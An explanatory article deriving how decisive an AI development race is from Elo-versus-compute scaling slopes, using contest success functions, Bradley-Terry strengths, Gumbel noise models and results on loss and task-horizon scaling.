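# Inferring how decisive an AI race is from scaling laws and Elo-versus-compute curves

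## Elo ratings, compute and what makes a race decisive

An AI race is a competition between companies, or between states, to be the first to build a very capable AI. The rivals rarely have equal resources, and this inequality matters more the more decisive the race is. A race is decisive if a small advantage in resources gives a large advantage in the chance of winning. If luck settles much of the outcome, the race is indecisive, and a developer with half its rival's budget still has a reasonable chance.

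Most people who need a figure for how decisive an AI race is guess it, but experiments with game-playing programs seem to offer a measurement. Researchers have trained such programs with widely differing amounts of compute, played them against one another, and plotted their Elo ratings against the compute used. One can use the slope of the plot to calculate how often a program beats a rival trained with half as much compute. It is much less clear whether a figure taken from single games applies to a race between the programs' developers.

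### How effort buys a chance of winning

Contest success functions are economists' standard tool for modeling competitions in which effort improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. These formulas convert the rivals' efforts into each one's probability of winning. *Contest Functions*, a survey by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, lists lobbying, lawsuits, advertising, patent races, sport and war among the applications. It compares the formulas to the production functions of ordinary economics, except that the output is a probability and the opponent's effort lowers it. Effort can mean money, soldiers or hours of work. For AI developers, the natural candidate is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system.

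The most common contest success function is the ratio form, or Tullock form, after the economist Gordon Tullock, who applied it to people competing for government favours. If A and B are the two efforts, then

probability that A wins = A^r / (A^r + B^r)

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, writes the same thing as odds, which are easier to work with. The odds in A's favour are (A/B)^r, where r is the decisiveness exponent.

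If one developer has twice the compute of another, its odds of winning are 2^r to 1. At r = 0 the odds are 1 to 1, so the extra compute gives no advantage. At r = 1 they are 2 to 1, so the larger developer wins two times in three. At r = 10 they are 1,024 to 1. As r grows without limit, the smaller developer's chance of winning approaches zero, however narrow the lead. Hirshleifer points out that the well-known equations for military combat that Frederick Lanchester published in 1916 amount to this limiting case, in which the side with the larger force, after an adjustment for fighting effectiveness, always wins.

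The larger developer's chance of winning, for a few other leads and exponents, works out as follows.

| r | 10% more compute | Twice the compute | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% | 76% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% | 91% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% | 99% |
| 10 | 72% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

A 10% lead in compute gives almost no advantage unless the exponent r is well above 2. Anyone who thinks a slight edge in chips will settle an AI race is therefore implicitly assuming a large r.

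A toy model from the AI researcher Paul Christiano illustrates what r = 1 means. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), a study of programs that play Hex, describes the model. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent holds two thirds of all the numbers, so it has a two-thirds chance of holding the highest. The same reasoning works for any ratio of compute. If research consisted of many independent, equally promising attempts and only the best one counted, r would be 1.

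The exponent r also affects who has a reason to spend more. Hirshleifer shows that when r is below 1, each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance of winning than the one before. When r is above 1, a contestant who starts far behind gets increasing returns at first. By his formula, at r = 3 returns increase until the contestant reaches about 79% of its rival's effort. With that exponent, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute gains very little from a small purchase of chips, but a good deal from one large enough to bring it nearly level.

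In the ratio form, multiplying both efforts by the same number doesn't change either side's chance of winning, so two units against one is the same contest as two billion against one billion. Hirshleifer argues for an alternative, the difference form, in which the chance of winning depends on the gap between the efforts. A lead of ten units then gives the same chance of winning whether the efforts are 20 and 10 or 1,010 and 1,000. One of his reasons was that under the ratio form, a side that makes no effort is certain to lose to an opponent that makes any, whereas real adversaries who give up without a fight often keep something. The two forms conflict when applied to a single measure of effort, but game ratings use both by applying them to two different scales.

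### Elo ratings and the strengths behind them

The physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised the rating system that the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960 and the World Chess Federation in 1970. An Elo rating is a skill score with one job: the difference between two players' ratings should predict how they will do against each other. The prediction takes the form of an expected score, which is the probability of winning plus half the probability of a draw:

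expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

An expected score of 0.75 could mean that A wins three games in four and loses the fourth, or that A wins half the games and draws the other half. Both cases give the same difference in Elo rating. In a game without draws, such as Hex, the expected score equals the probability of winning.

The 400 in the formula is a convention that sets the size of a point. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or an expected score of 0.91. A lead of 120 points means odds of almost exactly 2 to 1, or an expected score of 0.67. A lead of 30 points means odds of about 1.19 to 1, or an expected score of 0.54, and it would take several hundred games to reliably distinguish a lead that small from luck. Adding rating gaps multiplies the odds, so a lead of 800 points means odds of 100 to 1.

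Each Elo rating corresponds to a positive number called the player's Bradley-Terry strength. Player A's expected score against player B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. A rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength (Neumann and Gros, 2022, *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*), so strengths of 1, 10 and 100 correspond to ratings of 0, 400 and 800.

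The Bradley-Terry formula is the economists' ratio form with strengths in place of efforts and an exponent of 1. The Elo formula is a difference form with ratings in place of efforts. They make identical predictions because a rating is a strength on a logarithmic scale. So if we know how strength depends on compute, we have a contest success function for compute.

Players' strengths can't be observed directly, so statisticians infer them from a record of games by finding the ratings that make that record most probable. Only differences between ratings matter, because adding 1,000 points to every player's rating changes no predictions. This allowed Jones to set the rating of perfect play at zero, which works for his game, Hex, because another program can play perfectly on small boards. The system's main weakness, which Jones also notes, is that rating each player with a single number assumes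 that if A tends to beat B, and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. That assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, so Elo ratings of its strategies are uninformative.

### Compute, scaling laws and the logarithmic axis

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Neumann and Gros trained programs with AlphaZero, an algorithm in which a neural network learns a game by playing against itself. To estimate the compute used in a training run, they multiplied the number of training steps, the number of new data points per step, the number of lines of play that the program simulated before each move, and the FLOP needed to run the network once. They left out the compute used to update the network, because in their set-up the network ran about 2,000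 times for every pass that updated it.

Discussions of the AI industry often use "compute" to mean something other than training operations. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economic model of competing AI companies, Gan (2026) uses it to mean the chips, data centres and electricity that a company runs. The company divides its chips' time between serving customers, training stronger models and supporting safety research, so a company with twice its rival's chips may not use twice as many operations to train its best system. An exponent measured per training FLOP therefore applies directly to training operations and only indirectly to chips.

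A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates the performance of AI systems to a resource, such as compute, training data or network size, and that holds over many orders of magnitude. Jones explains that scaling laws let researchers use a series of small, cheap experiments to predict the results of large ones that few institutions could afford. The best-known example comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls as a power of the compute spent on training, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same fraction.

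Researchers plot compute on a logarithmic axis, partly for legibility. The largest training budgets in Jones's study ranged from 10^12 FLOP on a three-by-three board to 10^17 on a nine-by-nine board. On an ordinary axis long enough for the biggest run, a run with a hundredth of its compute would sit one percent of the way along, and most of the data would be crowded near the left edge. The better reason is that the ratio form takes compute ratios as its input, and equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal ratios. A doubling, for example, covers the same distance wherever it starts.

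When researchers plot the Elo ratings of self-trained game programs against the logarithm of compute, the best rating available at each level of compute often rises in a nearly straight line, then flattens as the programs approach perfect play. The scaling slope is the number of Elo points gained per tenfold increase in compute. Neumann and Gros remark that some scaling laws for game-playing programs went unnoticed because a power law looks like a straight line on such a plot, and nobody had converted the Elo points back into strengths.

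The exponent from a law like Kaplan's can't be used as r. Loss in such a law measures how well a system predicts text, while r describes how one system performs against another, and no general rule converts one into the other. Estimating r therefore requires head-to-head results. Even in board games, loss can be a poor guide to how playing strength scales, as Neumann and Gros found when they tested their networks' loss on positions generated by a game-solving program.

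### From a slope to an exponent

Skill, in Elo points, rises with the logarithm of compute, so a given ratio of compute always produces the same gap in ratings. If the noise in individual results has the distribution that the Elo formula assumes, a given gap in ratings always produces the same odds of winning. The odds therefore depend only on the ratio of the rivals' compute. They equal that ratio raised to the power r, where r is the scaling slope (in Elo points per tenfold increase in compute) divided by 400.

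Suppose, for illustration, that programs gain 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. Then r is 1, doubling compute adds 120 points, and the program with twice the compute has an expected score of 0.67. If programs gain only 100 points per tenfold increase, r is 0.25, a doubling adds 30 points, and the expected score is 0.54. For a doubling to add 400 points, programs would have to gain about 1,330 points per tenfold increase, and r would be about 3.3.

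The noise in this argument is the luck in a single game between two finished programs. Developers also face luck while building a program, such as whether a research idea works or a training run goes wrong. An exponent read off a plot of game ratings doesn't measure that luck, which could make a race between developers far less predictable than a match between their programs.

### Why modellers want a value for it

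Formal models of AI races generally include a parameter that plays the same role as r, and their conclusions depend on its value. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) calls it the decisiveness parameter and finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state has more reason to cut corners on safety when a small lead is enough to win. It also finds that public knowledge of each side's capabilities carries a lower risk of disaster than private knowledge, except when decisiveness is high. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing. It finds that near-certainty about what it takes to win encourages racing, while moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions under which a pause is rational.

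In the baseline of Gan's model, three racing companies face a 75% probability of catastrophe. Halving the race's decisiveness lowers this to 49%, and doubling it raises it to 81%, the highest the model allows with safety spending held fixed. Gan chose the baseline decisiveness, rather than measuring it, so that the companies in the model would race at a speed he had already assumed. The value also applies to months of lead rather than ratios of compute, so replacing it with even a perfectly measured r would require an estimate of how many months a given compute advantage is worth.

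## How logarithmic returns and logistic noise give a ratio-form contest

The ratio form results if skill grows with the logarithm of compute and the luck in a contest follows a logistic curve. Neither assumption is specific to games. If both hold for a contest between research programmes, or between companies' products, the same formula applies, though probably with a different exponent.

### From skill to odds

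Write C for the compute used to train a system, and suppose that

skill = a + b ln C

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of compute then adds about 0.69b to the system's skill. The constant a is the skill of a system trained with a single unit, and for now both rivals share it. Researchers have fitted the same line outside two-player games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) deals with agents that each learn a task alone. It compares them in simulated two-player games, converts the win rates into Elo ratings, and fits a straight line to the best rating at each level of log compute.

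Suppose also that

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A's skill − B's skill) / θ))

Here θ is the amount of luck, in the same units as skill. A lead of θ gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3θ gives 95%. If θ is tiny, the more skilled player wins nearly every time.

The logistic curve is partly a convenience, but it can also be derived exactly from a model of noisy performance. In this model, each player's performance is its skill plus a random shock, and the better performance wins. If the shocks are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use to describe the largest of many random values, then the difference between two shocks follows a logistic distribution. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024), a paper on the design of contests, traces this argument back at least to work by the economist Daniel McFadden in 1974.

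To combine the two assumptions, start with the skill gap:

A's skill − B's skill = (a + b ln C_A) − (a + b ln C_B) = b ln(C_A / C_B)

The constant a has cancelled. Now divide the gap by θ, change its sign and take the exponential. The exponential undoes the logarithm, and the factor b/θ becomes a power:

exp(−(b/θ) ln(C_A / C_B)) = (C_B / C_A)^(b/θ)

Call that power r and put the result back into the logistic formula:

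probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + (C_B / C_A)^r), where r = b/θ

Multiplying the top and bottom by C_A^r gives the ratio form:

probability that A wins = C_A^r / (C_A^r + C_B^r)

Neumann and Gros published this formula for AlphaZero agents, using Elo ratings. They point out that if ratings rise by c points for every tenfold increase in some resource, Bradley-Terry strength is proportional to that resource raised to the power c/400. They applied this first to the number of parameters in the neural network and then to training compute. The compute version assumes that each agent's network is the best size for its compute budget, so it will overstate the chances of a developer that trains a network far too large or too small for that budget.

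### Why the units of skill drop out

Both b and θ are measured in units of skill, so their ratio r has no units. If a federation multiplied every chess rating by ten, b and θ would each grow tenfold and r would stay the same.

A low r can therefore mean either that compute adds little skill or that it adds a lot of skill but luck largely decides the outcome. Suppose r is 1, so that a program with half its rival's compute wins one game in three. If only θ changes, and it doubles, r falls to 0.5 and the weaker program wins 41% of games. An Elo plot can't distinguish the two cases, because the Elo formula fixes θ by convention at 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. Extra luck therefore flattens the slope, just as a smaller gain in skill from compute would.

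This convention is why r equals the scaling slope divided by 400. With b in Elo points, the scaling slope is b × ln 10, and dividing that by 400 gives b/θ. A slope per doubling converts in the same way:

r = (Elo points per tenfold increase) / 400 = (Elo points per doubling) / 120.4

The 120.4 is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 2. The table gives both slopes for four values of r, with the chance of winning at two leads in compute. The last column gives the lead a program would need to win nine times in ten. That lead is 9^(1/r), because a 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1.

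| r | Elo points per tenfold | Elo points per doubling | Chance of winning with 2 times the compute | Chance of winning with 10 times the compute | Lead needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 | 30 | 54% | 64% | 6,561 times |
| 0.55 | 220 | 66 | 59% | 78% | 54 times |
| 1 | 400 | 120 | 67% | 91% | 9 times |
| 1.25 | 500 | 151 | 70% | 95% | 5.8 times |

The 0.55 row matches what Neumann and Gros measured in Connect Four and Pentago, and the 1.25 row matches the slope Jones reported for Hex. In games with draws, the percentages are expected scores.

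The last column varies far more than the others. As r rises from 0.25 to 1.25, the win rate with a 2-to-1 compute lead rises only from 54% to 70%, but the lead needed for near-certainty falls from several thousand times to about six. A modest error in r therefore matters a lot when estimating how large a lead would settle a race, but fairly little when judging whether a 2-to-1 lead helps.

### Several rivals, and rivals with better algorithms

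With more than two contestants, the formula becomes

probability that i wins = C_i^r / (sum of C_j^r over all contestants j)

Independent Gumbel shocks guarantee this because they specify the joint distribution of all the contestants' luck. Assuming only that the noise in each pairing is logistic is not quite enough.

If three developers have 2, 1 and 1 units of compute and r is 1, the largest beats either rival alone two times in three and wins the three-way contest half the time. With r at 0.5 it wins the three-way contest 41% of the time, and with r at 2 it wins 67%. The exponent also determines whether the two smaller developers would do better by merging. At r = 1 their combined chance is 50% whether or not they merge. At r = 2 a merger raises it from 33% to 50%. At r = 0.5 a merger lowers it from 59% to 50%, because two separate attempts are then worth more than one attempt of twice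 the size.

In this formula, if one contestant drops out, the odds between those who remain don't change. Economists call this property Luce's choice axiom, and *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) relies on it in deriving the power form for contestants who differ in more than effort. This assumption is doubtful for AI developers, who read the same papers and hire from one another. Suppose three developers are equally matched, but two have bet on the same research idea and will succeed or fail together. The third developer then wins about half the time, but the formula gives it a one-in-three chance.

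Better algorithms are easy to add if they work like extra compute. Suppose A's algorithms achieve with one operation what B's achieve with m. A's effective compute is m × C_A, and

A's skill = a + b ln(m × C_A) = (a + b ln m) + b ln C_A

The better algorithms raise A's line without changing its slope, and they multiply A's odds of winning by m^r. A developer with half its rival's compute but algorithms four times as efficient has twice its rival's effective compute. It wins 67% of the time if r is 1 and 54% if r is 0.25. So a low r reduces the value of an algorithmic lead as much as that of a lead in chips.

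Contest theorists usually put the multiplier outside the power. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024), for instance, defines each contestant's strength as a_i × x_i^(r_i), where x_i is effort and a_i is efficiency. Here a_i corresponds to m^r rather than m, so if r is 0.5, a fourfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would enter the model as a multiplier of 2.

Progress that everyone shares cancels out of the odds. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares frontier developers, who spend more on training every year, with developers on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better hardware and published algorithms. If a frontier developer quadruples its spending each year and r is 0.5, its odds against the fixed-budget developer double each year, however fast the shared progress is. Shared progress does not cancel out against a fixed opponent. In the paper's example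 of chess, engines can keep gaining strength, but any cheap smartphone can already beat a world champion. The gap between the best engine and the phone matters only if they play each other.

Treating m as a constant may be too simple. Fogelson and colleagues use a constant multiplier, but they cite Gundlach and others, who found that much algorithmic progress helps large training runs more than small ones. That would give the developer with better algorithms a larger exponent as well as a larger multiplier. The odds would then depend on how much compute the developers had, as well as on the ratio between them. If A's exponent were 1.1 and B's were 1, a tenfold increase in both developers' compute would multiply A's odds by about 1.26, even though the ratio stayed the same.

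### Whether contest theory already had the link

Contest theorists have had nearly all of this derivation for decades. *Tournaments with a Standard* starts with additive effort and Gumbel shocks. It then defines a new effort variable as the exponential of the old one, which gives the ratio form. If the old variable is skill and the new one is compute, then skill is the logarithm of compute. This relationship is a change of variables in that paper, but for AI systems it is an empirical claim that can be tested with a plot. In *Aggregating Elo Ratings*, Seven (2026) notes that the Tullock formula with an exponent of 1 has the same ratio form as the Elo and Bradley-Terry models, though his paper does not involve compute.

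In race theory, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) comes closest to a complete link. It assumes that a developer's performance equals B × X^β, where X is the compute it devotes to performance and B is its productivity, and that its chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. Substituting the first formula into the second gives a ratio-form contest with r = β, which works for any number of rivals and allows for better algorithms. The paper cites Jones's Hex experiments in support of the power law.

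However, they set β to 0.5 for illustration in their worked example, rather than taking it from an Elo slope. Their other evidence for the power law includes studies of language models' loss, but an exponent for loss is the wrong quantity to use in a contest model, because "performance" in their formula has to mean Bradley-Terry strength for the shares to be probabilities of winning. No one in contest theory seems to have explicitly read r off a plot of Elo against compute and used it in a contest model, though it is a short step and someone may well have taken it in passing.

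Other race models use the logistic curve without the logarithm. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leading state's chance of winning when both states pause is a logistic function of its capability lead divided by a measure of technological uncertainty. If capability grew with the logarithm of compute, that uncertainty would correspond to θ, and the contest would take the ratio form.

Gan applies the logistic curve to arrival dates, but his model can be converted to the ratio form. Each month of lead multiplies a company's odds by about 1.08. A company that cuts research from 50% to 25% of its compute arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18. Its odds against a rival that stayed at 50% are about 1 to 1.36, which is what the ratio form gives for half the compute at r = 0.44. Gan chose the value of a month's lead, so this is not a measurement of r, but it places his contest between the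 top two rows of the table above.

### The highest random number wins

In Christiano's toy model, which Jones describes, compute buys random draws and the highest number wins. This leads to the ratio form with r exactly 1, without assuming a logarithm or a logistic curve. A reply to *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a post by the AI researcher Jacob Hilton, gives the proof: every draw is equally likely to be the largest, so a player's chance of winning is its share of all the draws. The numbers can come from any distribution, provided that both players use the same one and ties are impossible.

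Economists had the same model long before anyone trained a program to play Hex. As *Tournaments with a Standard* recounts, Fullerton and McAfee proposed in 1999 an innovation contest in which firms draw ideas at random and each uses its best one. Let H(x) be the probability that a single idea is worth less than x. The probability that all of a firm's ideas are worth less than x is then H(x)^C, where C is the number of draws. Writing u for H(x), the chance that A has the best idea is the integral, from u = 0 to u = 1, of

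C_A × u^(C_A − 1) × u^(C_B)

which equals C_A / (C_A + C_B). The first two factors describe where A's best idea falls, and the last is the chance that all of B's ideas are worse. Unlike the counting argument, this version also works when C isn't a whole number.

It also explains why two such different arguments lead to the same formula. Suppose the draws follow a Gumbel distribution, so that H(x) = exp(−e^(−x)). A player's best draw then has the distribution H(x)^C = exp(−e^(−(x − ln C))), which is the same curve shifted right by ln C. The best draw therefore behaves like a skill of ln C plus a Gumbel shock, which matches the two assumptions of the derivation with b and θ both equal to 1. Choosing a Gumbel distribution doesn't restrict the result, because only the ranking of the draws decides who wins, and one can transform any continuous distribution into a Gumbel without changing that ranking.

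A patent race works in a similar way. If each firm's breakthrough arrives at random, at a constant rate proportional to its compute, a firm's chance of being first is its share of the total compute. Fogelson and colleagues give an even simpler picture, for which they thank Toby Ord. Each player puts lottery tickets into a hat in proportion to its strength, and a single draw determines the winner. The lottery describes the Bradley-Terry formula for any r, so it doesn't explain why the number of tickets should be proportional to compute.

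Jones raised the toy model because a Hex program with twice its opponent's compute wins "roughly 2/3 of the time". He suggested that each program might effectively have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, but said that, on his evidence, he could only call the match a coincidence. Even in Hex the match is only approximate, since his fitted slope of about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute implies that the program with twice the compute wins 70% of the time. Neumann and Gros note that a win rate of two thirds would require an exponent of 1, whereas they calculate about 1.3 from his results.

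In his post, Hilton tests the idea on different data by treating a task as the opponent. The task draws one number for each subtask, so a longer task draws more numbers. An AI model completes the task if its highest number beats the task's highest number. If the number of subtasks is proportional to the time a person needs, the logistic curve of success against the logarithm of that time should have a slope of 1. Hilton took results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on tasks of known length, and found slopes between 0.71 and 1.13 for 14 AI models, most a little under 1. He attributes the shortfall to noise in the estimates of task length, which would flatten the curve.

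This is suggestive at best. The test doesn't include compute, so the slopes are not estimates of r. Hilton also says the data fit Ord's competing explanation about as well. In that explanation, a long task is a chain of short ones, each with the same chance of failure.

### What the toy model assumes about search

In the toy model, the thousandth attempt is no better than the first. But each version of AlphaZero's network learns from games that earlier versions played, and research teams learn from their failures. Such learning could make compute more valuable than the toy model implies, while repeated or overlapping attempts would make it less valuable. One can patch the model by supposing that C units of compute yield the equivalent of C^r independent draws. An exponent of 0.55 would then mean that doubling compute gives 46% more independent draws, and 1.25 would mean 138% more. Because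 r can take any value, the patched model fits any exponent and no longer predicts one.

The toy model also assumes that only the best draw counts and that the player can recognise it. These assumptions are reasonable for a search with a quick and reliable test, such as looking for a proof that a computer can check. They are much less reasonable for a board game, where a player has to find dozens of good moves and can lose by making one bad one. Ord makes this objection in his reply to Hilton. He finds it odd to compare only the highest numbers, and thinks it more natural to imagine a gauntlet of challenges of varying difficulty, all of which the system must pass. Training a large model looks more like the gauntlet, since brilliant work on the architecture can't make up for bad data or failing hardware.

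Another problem with applying the model to games is when the players draw their numbers. If two programs drew them once, during training, the one with the highest number would win every game. A win rate of two thirds over a thousand games requires both programs to draw a full new set before each game. Jones's pool of strategies doesn't obviously work like that. A program that picked one strategy at random from its pool would gain nothing from having a larger pool, and a program that always picked its best would play the same way each time.

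A single set of draws makes more sense for a race between developers, because the race happens only once. Each developer tries its ideas, and the best result wins. If AI research worked this way, r for the race would be 1 regardless of the slope the finished systems showed in games against each other, because luck would enter only during the search for ideas, before any games were played.

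## What changes when returns are not logarithmic or noise is not logistic

The ratio form has a single exponent because skill rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. If that relationship is curved, the exponent depends on how much compute the rivals have. If the noise isn't logistic, the exponent also depends on how far apart the rivals are. Either change could make an exponent measured in small experiments a poor guide to a race between much larger systems.

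### An exponent for each level of compute

When skill follows a curve, the fixed slope b gives way to the slope at a particular level of compute:

r(C) = (1/θ) × d(skill) / d(ln C)

The local exponent r(C) is the slope of the Elo curve at compute C, in points per tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400. Two rivals with nearly equal compute are in a ratio-form contest with that exponent. For rivals further apart, the exponent is the average of r(C) between them on the logarithmic compute axis. If r falls steadily on that axis from 1 at the smaller rival's compute to 0.5 at the larger's, a tenfold lead gives odds of 10^0.75, or 5.6 to 1, instead of 10 to 1.

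A language model's loss traces a curve of this kind. Researchers usually fit it with

loss = E + k × C^(−α)

where E is a floor that reflects the unpredictability of text itself, and k and α are positive constants. Suppose skill rises by s units for each unit that loss falls. Then

r(C) = (s × k × α / θ) × C^(−α)

The floor cancels out because it affects every rival's skill equally. With α at 0.15, r halves for every hundredfold rise in compute. However much compute a developer has, its odds of beating a rival with compute C can never exceed e^(r(C)/α). If r is 1 at the rival's level of compute, the limit is about 790 to 1. Once the rival has 10,000 times as much compute, r is 0.25, and a developer with unlimited compute would still beat it only 84% of the time.

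Now suppose instead that skill rises in proportion to raw compute, so that skill = a + hC. The local exponent becomes hC/θ, which grows with C, and the odds in A's favour are

exp(h × (C_A − C_B) / θ)

This is the difference form that Hirshleifer proposed, with compute as the effort. If two units of compute against one gives odds of 2 to 1, then 11 against 10 also gives 2 to 1, and 20 against 10 gives 1,024 to 1. Multiplying both rivals' budgets by ten would therefore turn the close two-against-one race into one that the rival with more compute is almost certain to win.

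| Skill rises in proportion to | r at the starting level | r at 100 times the compute | r at 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| the logarithm of compute | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the fall in loss (α = 0.15) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| raw compute | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, describe the choice between ratio and difference forms as a choice between multiplicative and additive noise. Bad luck that wastes a fifth of a training run is multiplicative, because a large developer loses more operations to it than a small one does. Additive luck would add or remove the same number of operations for both. Multiplicative noise seems more natural for AI training. In their difference-form contest, when noise is high or intermediate, at most one player makes any effort in equilibrium, so an analyst who picked that form for convenience could predict that all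 but one developer would drop out.

### Whether the leaders' advantage runs out

The best-known argument that compute will stop separating AI developers comes from Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. Their "meek" developer spends $1,000 on training every year. The frontier developer starts with the same budget and multiplies it by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from hardware that gives 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and from algorithms that multiply effective compute by 2.8. Both train on the same distribution of text, and their loss follows

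loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

The frontier developer pulls ahead at first. By their formula, the gap in loss peaks at roughly 0.20 after about 3.3 years, then shrinks to 0.09 by year ten and 0.01 by year twenty. The gap shrinks because both losses approach the same floor, and the slower developer keeps improving after the faster one has almost reached it. By year twenty, however, the frontier developer would be spending over $100 trillion a year, about as much as the whole world economy produces. The timing also depends heavily on α. With α = 0.057, an exponent from older scaling laws, the gap peaks after about ten years.

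Suppose the frontier developer's odds of winning a contest are 10 to 1 after 3.3 years, when the gap in loss is widest. If skill is linear in loss, its odds fall to 2.7 to 1 by year ten and 1.15 to 1 by year twenty. If skill is linear in log compute, its odds rise to about 1,000 to 1 by year ten and about a million to 1 by year twenty. Both assumptions give the same leader and similar early odds, but by year twenty the odds differ by a factor of nearly a million.

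Gundlach and colleagues have some evidence that capabilities converge too, not just loss. Benchmark scores have a maximum, so two models that both approach it must end up with similar scores. They also compared the best commercial models with the best ones in a fixed price range, and the gap in scores on one benchmark narrowed sharply. But that comparison fixes the price of running a model, not the cost of training it. When they used the number of parameters as a rough proxy for training compute, the data were inconclusive, and the gap looked constant or even growing.

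They also calculate how many tokens (words or pieces of words) of human text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts text better, with a 5% chance of error. The number is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, or 13 tokens when the gap is widest and about 220 in year twenty. They treat this rise as a sign of convergence, but 220 tokens is only a paragraph or two, so a judge with a few pages could still identify the better model almost every time. As they acknowledge, a real judge would need more text than an ideal one, but a tiny gap per token can still be decisive over a long enough comparison.

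They also limit their claim to models that learn to predict a fixed body of text, and are unsure whether it extends to models that learn from reinforcement or from their own generated data. They concede that in competitive games, a player with exponentially growing compute might keep widening its lead, at least until both sides approach perfect play.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson et al., 2026), the follow-up from the same group, works out how much a performance measure must flatten as compute grows for the gap between the frontier developer and a fixed-budget developer to close. The gap always closes if the measure has an upper limit. If it has none and grows reasonably smoothly, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that the logarithm of the fixed-budget developer's effective compute grows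 at about 0.55 times the frontier developer's rate. The ratio of the two logarithms therefore approaches a constant, so on a measure that grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, the gap also approaches a constant instead of closing.

At that boundary the local exponent r is proportional to 1/ln C. The frontier developer can therefore keep a permanent advantage even as r falls to zero, provided that r falls no faster than 1/ln C and the lead in compute keeps growing exponentially. When skill is linear in loss, r falls much faster than 1/ln C. If the lead stays at two to one, the developer's chance of winning returns to 50% as r falls to zero, however slowly r falls.

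### Measures that keep rising

The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete shows much less sign of flattening. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and a system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, plots these horizons against estimates of training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute goes with tasks about five times as long (10^0.694). The fit is loose, with compute accounting for 73% of the variation. As the post notes, it also doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. Qwen2 72B used about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon. A fit to four GPT models gives a factor of 3.2 instead of five.

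Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, come closer to isolating compute. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share nearly the same training methods. Over about four orders of magnitude, the horizon grew roughly as compute to the power 0.454, or 2.8 times for each tenfold increase. The curves levelled off slightly at the top. This may be partly because Llama's developers trained every size on the same text, which leaves the largest model with too little data for its size. Adjusting for this straightened the lines, but a curve with a falling slope still fitted a little better. Whitfill and colleagues say the evidence for a straight line is consistent with their theory but not decisive, partly because it rests on two families. They also inferred many horizons from benchmark scores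 instead of measuring them directly.

How can task length grow steadily while loss flattens? Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a simple answer. If a task consists of many steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any mistake is fatal, then the longest task that a model completes with probability s has

number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at one half, a model that gets 99% of steps right can manage a task of 69 steps. At 99.5% it can manage 138, and at 99.9% it can manage 693. Halving the error rate doubles the number of steps the model can manage, however small the error rate already is.

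In a test of this, models kept a running total of numbers that they looked up in a supplied list. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns, and the gains from size didn't seem to shrink. The formula assumes that steps are independent, but a model was more likely to make a mistake when its earlier answers contained mistakes. The formula therefore explains why horizons might grow without flattening, but it can't give an exact exponent.

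### Why the noise has to be on the same scale

Neither loss nor task length can show on its own whether returns to compute diminish, though they seem to give competing answers. According to Fogelson and colleagues, halving the error rate on a benchmark question means halving the part of the loss above its floor, which takes roughly 90 times the compute. If we measure skill by this part of the loss directly, each halving adds half as much skill as the one before, and r falls. If we measure skill by the number of halvings, each one adds the same amount, and r stays constant. Both scales rank every model in the same order and fit the same training runs well.

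They predict different contests only because each comes with the assumption that θ is constant on its own scale. Gundlach and colleagues mention running as a sport in which small differences have a large effect on who wins. Suppose that one sprinter is on average 0.2 seconds faster than another, and that luck shifts the difference between their times by about 0.2 seconds from race to race. If training halves both the average gap and the variation due to luck, their average times converge, but the faster sprinter wins exactly as often as before.

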